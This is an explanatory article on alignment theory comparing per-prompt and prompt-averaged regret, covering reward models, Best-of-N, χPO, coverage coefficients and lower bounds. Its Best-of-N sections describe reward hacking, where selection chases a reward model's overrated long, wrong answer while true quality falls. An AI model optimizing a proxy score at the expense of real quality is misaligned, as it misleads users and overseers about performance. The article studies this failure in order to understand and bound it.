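# Regret on each prompt with a given reward model, and regret averaged over a prompt distribution, in alignment theory

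## What is the difference between regret on one prompt and regret averaged over prompts?

Aligning a language model means getting it to produce the responses people want, such as correct proofs, working code or helpful advice. A newly trained model produces such responses some of the time, and an alignment algorithm makes them more frequent. Offline alignment trains the model further on a fixed dataset of human preferences. Inference-time alignment leaves the model unchanged, generates several responses to each prompt and chooses among them. Theorists usually measure an algorithm's performance by its regret, which is the quality lost compared with some better way of responding.

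Per-prompt regret is the loss on one prompt. Averaged regret is the mean of that loss over many prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. An algorithm can therefore have low averaged regret but high regret on some prompts. Theorems about the two quantities also start from different assumptions.

### Alignment as a one-step decision

The mathematics treats an exchange with a language model as a single decision. The model receives a prompt x, gives a whole response y, and the exchange ends. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this a contextual bandit, a term from reinforcement learning for problems in which each choice earns a reward and has no effect on later choices.

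A policy π is a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy, and the model before alignment is the base policy, π_ref. The true reward r*(x, y) is the actual quality of response y to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to some maximum. For example, it could be whether a proof passes a checker, or how well people would like the answer. The alignment algorithm has no access to the true reward, but it can query the reward model r̂(x, y), an imperfect estimate of the true reward. The reward model is typically a neural network trained on human comparisons between pairs of responses.

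Regret also depends on the comparator policy π*, the "better way of responding" in its definition. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the policy with the highest possible true reward, while *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows any policy. Allowing any policy is useful because the base policy may almost never write the best possible response, and an algorithm that only picks among the base policy's responses then has almost no chance of matching it. Comparing the algorithm with policies it could match is more informative.

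With these pieces in place, the value of a policy on a prompt is its expected true reward there:

J(π; x) = average of r*(x, y) over responses y from π(· | x)

Write π̂ for the policy that results from running the algorithm. Then

per-prompt regret at x = J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x)

averaged regret = average of J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x) over prompts x from ρ

where ρ is the prompt distribution, from which prompts supposedly come independently of one another.

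Per-prompt regret is already an average over the responses a model might give to that prompt. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the comparator always earns 1. A per-prompt regret of 0.01 could then mean that every response earns 0.99, or that one response in a hundred earns 0 and the rest earn 1.

### A prompt with three responses

Three more quantities appear in nearly every per-prompt theorem, and a small example shows how to compute them. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and only three responses are possible. The reward model scores longer responses too highly.

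| Response | Base policy | Comparator | True reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁: short, correct | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y₂: full, correct | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| y₃: very long, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The comparator's value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The base policy's value is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.62. An algorithm that returned one response from the base policy would therefore have a regret of 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20 on this prompt.

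The reward-model error ε²(x) is the mean squared gap between r̂ and r* on the base policy's responses. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, so

ε²(x) = 0.5 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.004 + 0.081 = 0.085

Almost all of this error comes from y₃. If the base policy gave y₃ once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, the same mistake would add less than 0.001 to the error. The measure gives little weight to mistakes on responses that the base policy rarely gives, and an algorithm may search for those responses if r̂ scores them highly.

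The coverage coefficient C(x) measures how far the comparator departs from what the base policy tends to write. For each response, divide the comparator's probability by the base policy's. Here the ratios are 0.4, 2 and 0. Then average them over the comparator's own responses:

C(x) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.68

C(x) is never less than 1, and it would equal 1 if the comparator were the base policy. Uniform coverage C∞(x) is the largest of the ratios, which is 2 here.

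The two coverage numbers are close on this prompt, but they can be far apart in other cases. If the comparator gives a response probability 0.1 and the base policy gives it 0.001, the ratio is 100, so C∞(x) is at least 100, but the response adds only 10 to C(x). Huang, Block and colleagues point out that for policies of a common exponential form, C∞(x) can be exponentially large while C(x) stays modest. So it matters a lot which one a theorem uses. The limits on what any algorithm can achieve on one prompt depend on C(x) and ε²(x).

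### Regret counts true reward, even when the reward model is given

Many per-prompt results assume that the algorithm is given a reward model, r̂. The algorithm chooses with r̂ because it has nothing else to choose with, but regret doesn't measure how well it scores on r̂, since both terms of the regret are averages of r*.

Hsu and colleagues use notation that makes the confusion less likely. They write J with a subscript for the reward, so a policy's expected true reward and its expected score under the reward model have different symbols, and they define regret with the true reward in both terms.

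The toy prompt shows how far apart the two values can get. Best-of-N is the simplest inference-time method: draw N responses from the base policy and return the one that the reward model scores highest. On this prompt it returns y₃ whenever y₃ turns up among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N. Otherwise it returns y₂ if it has one, and y₁ if not. Working through the probabilities gives:

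| N | Expected score under r̂ | Expected true reward | Per-prompt regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Best-of-N gets better at maximizing r̂ with every increase in N and eventually does so perfectly, but its regret falls a little and then climbs to more than three times its initial value. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as occurring when, past some threshold setting of the method, true reward drops below its value at the threshold while the reward model's score keeps rising. Here the threshold is N = 2.

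The same thing happens with real models. Huang, Block and colleagues ran Best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a small open-source reward model, OASST. Accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the score under the reward model stayed high. With Mistral-7B as the base policy and N = 8,192, accuracy was about 12% lower, in relative terms, than the base policy's.

Win rates can mislead in the same way. A win rate is how often a judge prefers one policy's response to another's, so it depends heavily on the judge. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, note that a high win rate under r̂ does not imply low regret when r̂ and r* disagree. On the toy prompt, Best-of-N with a very large N almost never loses to the base policy when r̂ is the judge, but its regret is 0.72.

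Some theory doesn't use this distinction and is easy to mistake for theory about regret. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) calculate how often Best-of-N beats the base policy and how far it drifts from that policy, both under the same reward that selects the responses. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, count this among the analyses that assume no discrepancy between the reward model and the true reward. Beirami et al.'s results are correct, and they are useful if the selector is what one cares about, for instance a proof checker, but they don't bound the loss when the selector is wrong.

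### What an average over prompts can conceal

Now let the prompt vary. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and an algorithm has a regret of 0.01 on 99% of prompts and 0.9 on the remaining 1%. Its averaged regret is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0099 + 0.009 = 0.0189

or about 0.019. Another algorithm might have a regret of 0.0189 on every prompt without exception. A theorem about averaged regret cannot tell these two apart. Somebody who happens to send one of the bad prompts to the uneven algorithm loses 0.9, nearly fifty times the average, and nothing in the averaged figure identifies which prompts those are.

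Nearly half of the 0.0189 comes from the 1% of prompts that are bad, so the average is sensitive to ρ. If bad prompts become 2% of the traffic, averaged regret rises to 0.0278, even though the algorithm and its regret on each prompt are unchanged. For a user who sends only bad prompts, the average is 0.9. Per-prompt regret does not depend on ρ because its definition does not include ρ.

Averaging also lets negative regret on some prompts cancel positive regret on others. Regret can be negative because the comparator can be any policy, so an algorithm may beat it on some prompts. An algorithm that beats the comparator by 0.3 on half of all prompts and loses to it by 0.3 on the other half has an averaged regret of zero. This counts as keeping up with the comparator only if gains for some users make up for losses to others, and averaging treats them as if they do.

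A developer who serves millions of prompts and cares about total quality should still look at averaged regret. The theorems that bound it also give a guarantee that starts from raw preference data, which per-prompt theorems aren't meant to provide.

### The reward model is a second source of chance

The reward model r̂ is trained on that raw preference data before any prompt arrives, and a different sample of preferences would have produced a different r̂. A theorem can therefore treat the dataset as either random or fixed, just as it can the prompt. The two choices are separate but easy to confuse.

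In the offline alignment problem studied by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, the prompts and the dataset are both random. Each prompt is drawn from ρ, the base policy writes two responses to it, and a noisy judge labels the one it prefers. The algorithm learns a policy from n such comparisons. The main theorem bounds averaged regret "with probability at least 1−δ" over the draw of the dataset, so the bound can fail for a small fraction δ of the datasets one might have collected.

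Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, separate chance in the training sample from chance in the new prompt. In their setting a response is either good or bad, and the algorithm must learn from labeled examples to pick a good one from a batch of candidates. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the chance of picking a bad response on a new prompt is at most ε (a tolerance, unrelated to the reward-model error above). If δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, at least 95% of training samples must yield a selector that errs no more than 1% of the time. But the 1% is an average over new prompts and their candidates, so all the errors may fall on one rare type of prompt, where the selector errs every time. A smaller δ doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the training sample more likely to yield a selector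 that meets the 1% average.

Regret can also vary when there is only one prompt, because the dataset is random. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four responses, two of which the base policy produces with probability 1/(2n) each. One of these two rare responses is excellent and the other is worthless, and the preference data are supposed to reveal which. A dataset of n comparisons contains 2n responses, so for large n there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in it. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learned reward model may rank the two responses in the wrong order.

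Huang, Block and colleagues fix both the reward model and the prompt. In an appendix, they name two differences from offline alignment. They take r̂ "as a given", which removes the preference dataset from the problem, and they take the prompt to be "arbitrary and fixed", whereas offline alignment assumes prompts are drawn independently from ρ. They call this studying regret on a "per-instance basis" with respect to both. The only remaining randomness is in the responses the algorithm samples and in its own random choices.

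The word "arbitrary" means that the bounds hold for every prompt, including one unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The bounds are weaker for some prompts than for others because they contain ε²(x) and C(x), which depend on the prompt x. If the reward model is very inaccurate on x, then ε²(x) is large and the bound correctly allows for a large regret. The question is how well one can do with a given reward model, which may not be good on every prompt. This fits the common situation in which a developer downloads a reward model that somebody else trained and cannot control its quality.

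Later papers have mostly adopted the definitions unchanged. Jain and colleagues write the reward model with a subscript D for its training dataset. They want to stop an observer from working out whose preferences went into the model, so they have to consider what happens when the dataset changes. But for regret, they assume a reward model with a given error on the prompt, as Huang, Block and colleagues do.

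When the reward model is given and only the prompt varies, averaging needs little extra theory. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, fix the prompt and say that this involves "no loss of generality", since anyone who wants an average over prompts can take it at the end. This is right for their proofs, because a bound that holds at every prompt x can be averaged over prompts. The averaged bound depends on how the original bound varies with x. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of Best-of-N from the base policy is at most log(N) − (N − 1)/N on any prompt. This expression does not contain x, so the same bound on the average follows immediately. Regret bounds do vary with the prompt, because they depend on ε²(x) and C(x), which can differ enormously between an easy prompt and a strange one.

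Experiments in this literature tend to report averages over prompts, even where the theorems bound regret on each prompt. For example, Huang, Block and colleagues report GSM8K accuracy as a mean over all the problems in the test set. A 12% drop in such a mean could come from a slight loss on most problems or a collapse on a few.

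## What can be proved when regret is averaged over prompts?

Most theorems about averaged regret concern offline alignment, so they have to cover both learning from human preferences which responses are good and changing the policy to match. A well-developed example is the analysis of chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), an algorithm that Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

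### From comparisons to a policy

The only evidence about true reward in the offline setting is the judge's n choices between pairs of responses. To use it, a theorist has to assume some link between choices and rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that the judge prefers y to y′ = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

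In the blue-sky example, the full correct answer has a true reward of 0.9 and the long wrong one has 0.1, a gap of 0.8, so the judge picks the correct answer about 69% of the time. The judge's choices depend only on this gap. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them, so we cannot infer the absolute level of reward from the data. Regret doesn't depend on that level either, because it is also a difference between rewards on the same prompt.

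The developer next chooses a class of candidate reward functions, typically a neural network with adjustable weights, and finds the candidate that makes the observed choices most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one,

r̂ = the candidate r that maximizes the sum of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset

The last step is policy optimization. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer seeks the policy that maximizes average r̂ minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

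Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two steps. The best policy under the KL penalty satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the developer can put the policy's log-ratios into the likelihood and fit the policy without a separate reward model.

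### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The responses in the dataset come from the base policy, so the fitted reward is reliable mainly on responses that the base policy tends to write. The amount of data an algorithm needs therefore depends on coverage. For averaged regret, coverage is measured by the average of C(x) over prompts from ρ. C(π) denotes this average when π replaces the comparator in the definition.

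An algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs grows with C(π*), the coverage of the comparator alone. It has only an all-policy guarantee if the amount grows with the largest C(π) of any policy in the class it searches, which can be far larger than C(π*). Suppose the class contains a policy that always gives a response that the base policy gives one time in a million. Then the largest C(π) is at least a million, and the all-policy guarantee requires about a million times as much data as a single-policy guarantee against a comparator that resembles the base policy.

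By about 2021, researchers in offline reinforcement learning had worked out how to get single-policy guarantees through pessimism, which means marking down any option whose value the data leave uncertain. In 2023 Zhu, Jordan and Jiao applied pessimism to alignment. For policies that depend linearly on a fixed set of features, they showed that the standard methods scale with all-policy coverage and gave a pessimistic algorithm that does better. Extending this to language models was difficult. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, later algorithms either placed restrictive conditions on the policies or needed calculations that nobody can carry out faithfully on a large model, such as an explicit uncertainty bonus for each response.

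### Why a KL penalty is too weak

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the data, but it grows too slowly to be an effective form of pessimism. For example, a policy might always give one response to which the base policy assigns probability 1/(2n). A dataset of n comparisons may well not contain this response. The policy's coverage coefficient is 2n, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only log(2n). For n = 10,000, these are 20,000 and 9.9. To deter the policy from such a response, the penalty weight β has to be roughly 1/log n or more, and a β that large also restrains the policy where the fitted reward is right.

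Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove this by adding a second prompt to the earlier four-response example, in which the data may miss both rare responses. Prompts A and B are equally common, and on each the base policy gives a safe response half the time. On prompt A, the safe response has reward 1/2, one rare response has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. On prompt B, the safe response has a small reward of order 1/log n, and the others have reward 0. The comparator always gives the safe response, so its coverage coefficient is only 2.

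When the data miss both rare responses, the fitted reward may favor the wrong one. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO puts about half its probability or more on that worthless response to prompt A. If β is larger, DPO stays so close to the base policy on prompt B that it keeps giving responses with zero reward, and its averaged regret is at least log 2/(16 log n). Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million only halves this lower bound, whereas regret of order 1/√n would fall by a factor of 100.

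The construction needs the second prompt because a β of 1/log n would work well on prompt A alone, but DPO uses the same β on both prompts. In 2024, several groups proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO as a kind of pessimism, but this fails on the same construction. The guarantees for these proposals require a convex class of rewards or policies, which neural networks don't form.

### The χPO objective

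χPO replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient C(π) up to a constant scaling and shift. So the policy pays directly for poor coverage. For the policy in the example above, the penalty is about β × 20,000 instead of β × 9.9.

In code the change to DPO is a single line. χPO picks the policy π in a class Π that maximizes the sum over the dataset of

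log σ(β φ(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β φ(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))), where φ(z) = z + log z

DPO has φ(z) = log z, and χPO adds a z term that comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed, though its weight can be arbitrarily small, because a pure chi-squared penalty can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the reward can't be replaced by an expression in the policy. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to [−2R_max, 2R_max], where R_max is the largest possible true reward.

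The mixed penalty makes the optimal policy much less greedy than KL does. Under KL, the policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R_max/β), compared with about 1 + R_max/β under the mixed penalty. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, those factors are 22,026 and 11, ignoring constants.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem needs two assumptions besides Bradley–Terry. The first is realizability, which means that Π contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This amounts to assuming that some setting of the network's weights gets the reward differences right on every prompt. The second is that, for every policy π in Π, the implicit reward β φ(π/π_ref) differs by at most V_max between any two responses to the same prompt.

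Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset, χPO satisfies the following for every comparator π* at once, up to constant factors:

averaged regret ≤ V_max e^(2R_max) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β C(π*) + V_max² e^(4R_max) log(|Π|/δ)/(β n)

The first term comes from errors in the implicit reward on the comparator's responses. The second is bias, the price of holding the policy back when the reward is accurate. The third is overoptimization, which gets worse as β shrinks and the policy chases errors more freely. The β that balances the last two is proportional to 1/√(n C(π*)), and with it the whole bound has the form

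averaged regret ≤ constant × V_max e^(2R_max) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Halving the regret requires four times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons needed depends on the policy class Π through log|Π|, so squaring the number of candidate policies only doubles it.

The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A judge picks the better response 99.3% of the time if its reward is higher by 5, and 99.8% of the time if it is higher by 6. Distinguishing these two cases takes many comparisons. The factor e^(2R_max) is about 7 when R_max = 1 and about 22,000 when R_max = 5. Huang, Zhan and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to the model and note that it appears in all the earlier work.

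Setting β correctly requires knowing C(π*), which depends on the comparator. A developer who doesn't know it can set β proportional to 1/√n. The bound then grows with C(π*) rather than √C(π*), but it still holds for all comparators simultaneously. When the policy class comes from a class of reward functions, some β achieves the better rate for every comparator, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that β from data.

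The bound is useful for seeing how regret scales with the amount of data, but not for estimating how much data is needed. The appendix gives an explicit constant of 68 for χPO. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C(π*) = 2 and log(|Π|/δ) = 20 (tiny for a neural network), the bound requires about four billion comparisons to guarantee an averaged regret of 0.1.

The experiments are small, but their results are in the direction the theory predicts. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with reference ones. At a common setting for DPO (β = 0.05, one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes with the same β, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. The χPO runs used a modified φ with extra tuning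 parameters for numerical stability, so they don't test the theorem's exact algorithm.

### Where independent prompts enter the proof

The proof starts from a standard fact about maximum likelihood. If the n examples are independent draws and the true preference model is among the candidates, then the fitted preference probabilities are close to the true ones on average over new draws from the same distribution. The average squared Hellinger distance between them is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. This step uses the assumption that prompts are drawn independently from ρ, so that a good fit on the sampled prompts implies a small expected error over ρ. The result does not bound the error on prompts from another distribution.

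This works even though most prompts never appear in the dataset, because the candidates are functions of the prompt, and the same weights determine the rewards on seen and unseen prompts. Suppose, to simplify, that a single comparison on a prompt where a candidate is wrong rules it out. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of prompts survives 1,000 random comparisons with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. With many candidates, some might survive by luck, which is why log|Π| appears in the bound. But a candidate that is wrong on only one prompt in a million survives the same number of comparisons with probability 0.999.

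The distance between probabilities then converts into an error in reward differences, with an extra factor of e^(4R_max). The resulting mean squared error, ε²_stat, is averaged over prompts from ρ and pairs of responses from the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses of any other policy π is at most about √(C(π) ε²_stat).

If that were all, the regret bound would contain √(C(π*) ε²_stat) for the comparator and √(C(π̂) ε²_stat) for the learned policy. The learned policy could be any member of Π, so the guarantee would be all-policy. What rescues it is that χPO's policy is also the best policy under the mixed penalty when its own implicit reward is the objective. The penalty on the learned policy therefore enters the bound with a minus sign. Leaving out constants, the proof has to control

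√(C(π̂) ε²_stat) − β C(π̂)

and this is never more than ε²_stat/(4β), however large C(π̂) is. The learned policy's coverage drops out and leaves the overoptimization term. A KL penalty can't do this, since it may be only the logarithm of the coverage that it would have to cancel.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues also analyze a two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, in which the developer first fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy on a separate set of n_x unlabeled prompts. The bound has an additional term of order R_max √(log(|Π|/δ)/n_x), because the policy now has to generalize from those prompts to the rest of ρ. Unlabeled prompts are easy to collect, so a developer can make this term small by using more of them. This version also avoids the dependence on V_max.

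### Which assumptions later work relaxes

Real preferences may not follow Bradley–Terry. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that single-policy guarantees are then impossible in general. They construct two problems in which the base policy covers an ideal policy well, but for every algorithm, there is at least one of the two where rival policies can beat its output by a fixed margin, no matter how much data it has. They compare against rival policies because regret can't be defined without a reward.

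Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, do not assume the Bradley–Terry model but need stronger coverage conditions. They measure a policy by how often the judge prefers its responses to the base policy's. Their algorithm estimates the judge's preferences and the base policy, and the bound contains the product of the two errors. This term is 0.01 if both errors are 0.1, and zero if either estimate is exact. The theorem assumes an all-policy condition, that π/π_ref has a finite upper bound for every policy in the class.

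Other work keeps Bradley–Terry but relaxes the assumption of clean, public labels. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or randomized for privacy. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) gives another private version whose guarantee still relies on single-policy coverage. Its bound includes a factor (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. Both papers still assume realizability and average regret over ρ.

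Some results get faster rates by measuring performance differently. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract the KL penalty from the true reward, so the target is the best penalized policy. Getting within ε of it takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with at least 1/ε² for ordinary regret. At ε = 0.01, that is a factor of 100. Their algorithm uses an explicitly pessimistic reward estimate, and they prove that the number of samples must depend on single-policy coverage under a KL penalty. With penalties that curve more strongly, such as chi-squared, they need no coverage condition. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate with the order of the two policies in the KL divergence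 reversed.

These rates are a smaller improvement than they seem if one cares about true reward. A policy can match the penalized target exactly and still fall short of the best true reward, because the target stays close to the base policy. Making β small enough to remove that loss also removes the fast rate. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that the bound goes back to 1/√n when β falls below a threshold of order 1/√n.

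Most of these theorems assume that the developer solves the policy optimization problem exactly. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyze the training procedure itself. With n training prompts and T steps of gradient ascent, they bound the shortfall in the KL-penalized objective by terms of order n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4), or n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/8) for the stochastic version. The stochastic rate is very slow. Ignoring constants, T^(−1/8) takes 100 million steps to reach 0.1. They also assume that reward is linear in known features and that true rewards are available during training, so their analysis doesn't cover learning from human comparisons or errors in the reward model.

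The assumption that training and deployment share the same ρ is probably the least realistic one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) relaxes it by letting the labeled prompts and the deployment prompts come from different distributions. The reward model's error then grows by at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. If coding questions make up 5% of the labeled prompts and 50% of the deployment prompts, and the mix within the coding and non-coding groups stays the same, the prompt factor is √(0.95 × (0.5/0.95)² + 0.05 × (0.5/0.05)²), or about 2.3.

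Tang and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's measured score and its true score, not its regret, so a bad policy can satisfy the bound if its score is measured accurately. The bound also shows why the number of distinct prompts matters so much. With n prompts and K responses to each, the sampling error has one part of order 1/√n and another of order 1/√(nK). Generating more responses per prompt shrinks only the second. For a fixed total number of responses, it is therefore best to generate one response each to as many prompts as possible. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that the error from sampling prompts also dominates the error from sampling responses when models' rewards come from automatic checks.

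### What the average leaves open on a named prompt

None of these theorems gives a useful bound for a particular prompt. The χPO theorem bounds only the average regret, even though realizability and the limit V_max must hold for every prompt. Both ε²_stat and C(π*) are averages over ρ, so a rare prompt can have a very inaccurate reward, or a comparator that the base policy hardly covers, with almost no effect on either number.

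How large the regret can be on such a prompt depends on how much structure the function class shares across prompts. Zhao and colleagues measure this by comparing pairs of candidate reward functions. For a given prompt and response, they divide the squared difference between two candidates' rewards by the average squared difference on the data distribution, and take the largest such ratio over all pairs. If it is small, candidates that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree on that prompt and response.

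When each prompt-response pair has its own free parameter, the quantity is 1/(ρ(x) π_ref(y | x)). For a prompt with probability one in a million and a response that the base policy gives one time in ten, this is 10 million. The lack of shared parameters also worsens the bounds on average regret. The bounds for this case in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* grow with the number of distinct prompts.

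When the reward is linear in d features, the quantity is much smaller, averaging d over the data distribution however many prompts there are. It can still be large for a prompt whose features are unlike those in the data, and these are the prompts for which a user would most want a guarantee. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues point to heuristic approximations of the quantity.

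## How small can regret be on one prompt when the reward model is imperfect?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues study how well any algorithm can respond to a prompt x using a given reward model. In the worst case, every algorithm has regret of at least about √(C(x)·ε²(x)), and a good algorithm can achieve this up to a constant factor.

### The sample-and-evaluate framework

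An algorithm in this framework learns about the prompt x only by drawing a response y from the base policy and observing y, its probability π_ref(y | x) and its score r̂(x, y). Each draw counts as one query, and after N queries the algorithm returns a response. Best-of-N is one such algorithm, though it doesn't use the probabilities.

The number of queries is a proxy for computation. Unlike the time per query, it doesn't depend on the hardware or the size of the models, so the same theorem applies to any language model and reward model. Optimization theorists similarly count how often a method evaluates a function. Sriraman and Block justify the framework by pointing to inference software such as vLLM, which can quickly sample and score many responses in parallel.

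The framework comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), which studied models that train on their own best responses, where "best" means most probable under the model itself. In that setting, the algorithm samples n prompts from a distribution and N responses to each, making n × N queries. The 2025 version uses a single prompt and replaces the model's own probabilities, which the algorithm can compute exactly, with a reward model that may be wrong.

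Most of the terms in the χPO bound then disappear. Without a preference dataset or a prompt distribution, the bound has no n, no δ and no exponential factor from the Bradley–Terry model. It also no longer depends on the policy class Π, because the algorithm only has to respond to x, so no single network has to represent good behavior on every prompt. The remaining term is √(C(x)·ε²(x)).

The difficulty of learning from preferences is now contained in ε²(x), which the theory treats as given. Whether a developer can determine its value for a particular prompt is a separate problem.

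### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Suppose the possible responses to x fall into 16 groups, and the base policy gives a response from each group with probability 1/16. The reward model scores every response 0. The true reward is v for every response in one group and 0 for all other responses, and the algorithm doesn't know which group has reward v.

The reward model is wrong by v on one sixteenth of the base policy's responses, so ε²(x) = v²/16. Let the comparator draw only from the good group, in the same proportions as the base policy does. It gives each of those responses 16 times as often as the base policy, so C(x) = 16, and its value is v. Therefore

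√(C(x)·ε²(x)) = √(16 × v²/16) = v

Now consider any algorithm. Whichever group is good, it sees the same responses, the same probabilities and the same scores of 0, so its behavior can't depend on which group is good. Its chances of returning a response from each of the 16 groups add up to 1, so for at least one group the chance is 1/16 or less. If that group is the good one, the algorithm earns at most v/16 and its regret is at least

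(15/16) v = (15/16) √(C(x)·ε²(x))

More queries don't help, because even unlimited queries would only reveal the base policy and the reward model exactly, and these give no information about which group is good.

The same argument works with K groups, each with probability 1/K. Then C(x) = K, and for some choice of the good group, the algorithm's regret is at least (1 − 1/K) √(C(x)·ε²(x)). For example, if the root-mean-square error ε(x) is 0.1 and there are 100 groups, then v = 1, and the regret can be 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

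Proposition 2.3 of the paper extends this to any base policy. Fix a prompt x, a base policy, an algorithm, and a number K that is at least 16 and no larger than the highest coverage coefficient of any policy on x. Then there exist a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most ε²(x), and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most K, for which

per-prompt regret ≥ ¼ √(K·ε²(x))

The highest possible coverage coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. On the blue-sky prompt, that is 1/0.1 = 10, which is below the proposition's lower limit of 16, so the proposition doesn't apply there. Language models have so many possible responses that the upper limit hardly matters. The lower limit comes from the arithmetic of the proof. If the responses divide into two equally likely groups, the group argument gives a regret of at least ½ √(C(x)·ε²(x)) even when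 C(x) = 2.

The proposition fixes the algorithm before the comparator. This order is essential because an algorithm that knew the comparator in advance could imitate it and have no regret, however bad the reward model. Jain and colleagues call the limit the "regret skyline" and use it as the benchmark for their private algorithms, but they restate it without the range for K. Their version could be misread as covering a comparator fixed in advance, such as the base policy. The limit fails in that case, because an algorithm that returns a single draw from the base policy has zero regret against it. The limit applies to an algorithm that must compete with every comparator whose coverage coefficient is at most K, without knowing which of them is good.

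### How the paper's proof works

Huang, Block and colleagues also start with a reward model that scores everything 0. They then design the true reward to hurt the particular algorithm. If π̂ is the algorithm's policy and π* is some comparator, they set

r*(x, y) = ε(x) × (π*(y | x) − π̂(y | x)) / (π_ref(y | x) √S)

where S is the sum over all responses of (π* − π̂)²/π_ref. This reward is positive on responses that the comparator gives more often than the algorithm, and negative on those that the algorithm gives more often. Dividing by √S makes the reward model's mean squared error exactly ε²(x). The regret works out as ε(x)√S, so it only remains to find a comparator for which S is at least K/16.

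If the algorithm's coverage coefficient is above K/8, the comparator is the base policy, and S equals the algorithm's coverage coefficient minus 1, which is at least K/16. Otherwise, the comparator mixes the base policy with a policy that always gives the rarest response, weighted so that the mixture's coverage coefficient is between K/2 and K. Then S is at least K/8. So an algorithm that moves far from the base policy may give bad responses, and one that stays close may miss good ones. A reward model that scores every response 0 can't help the algorithm choose between moving far and staying close.

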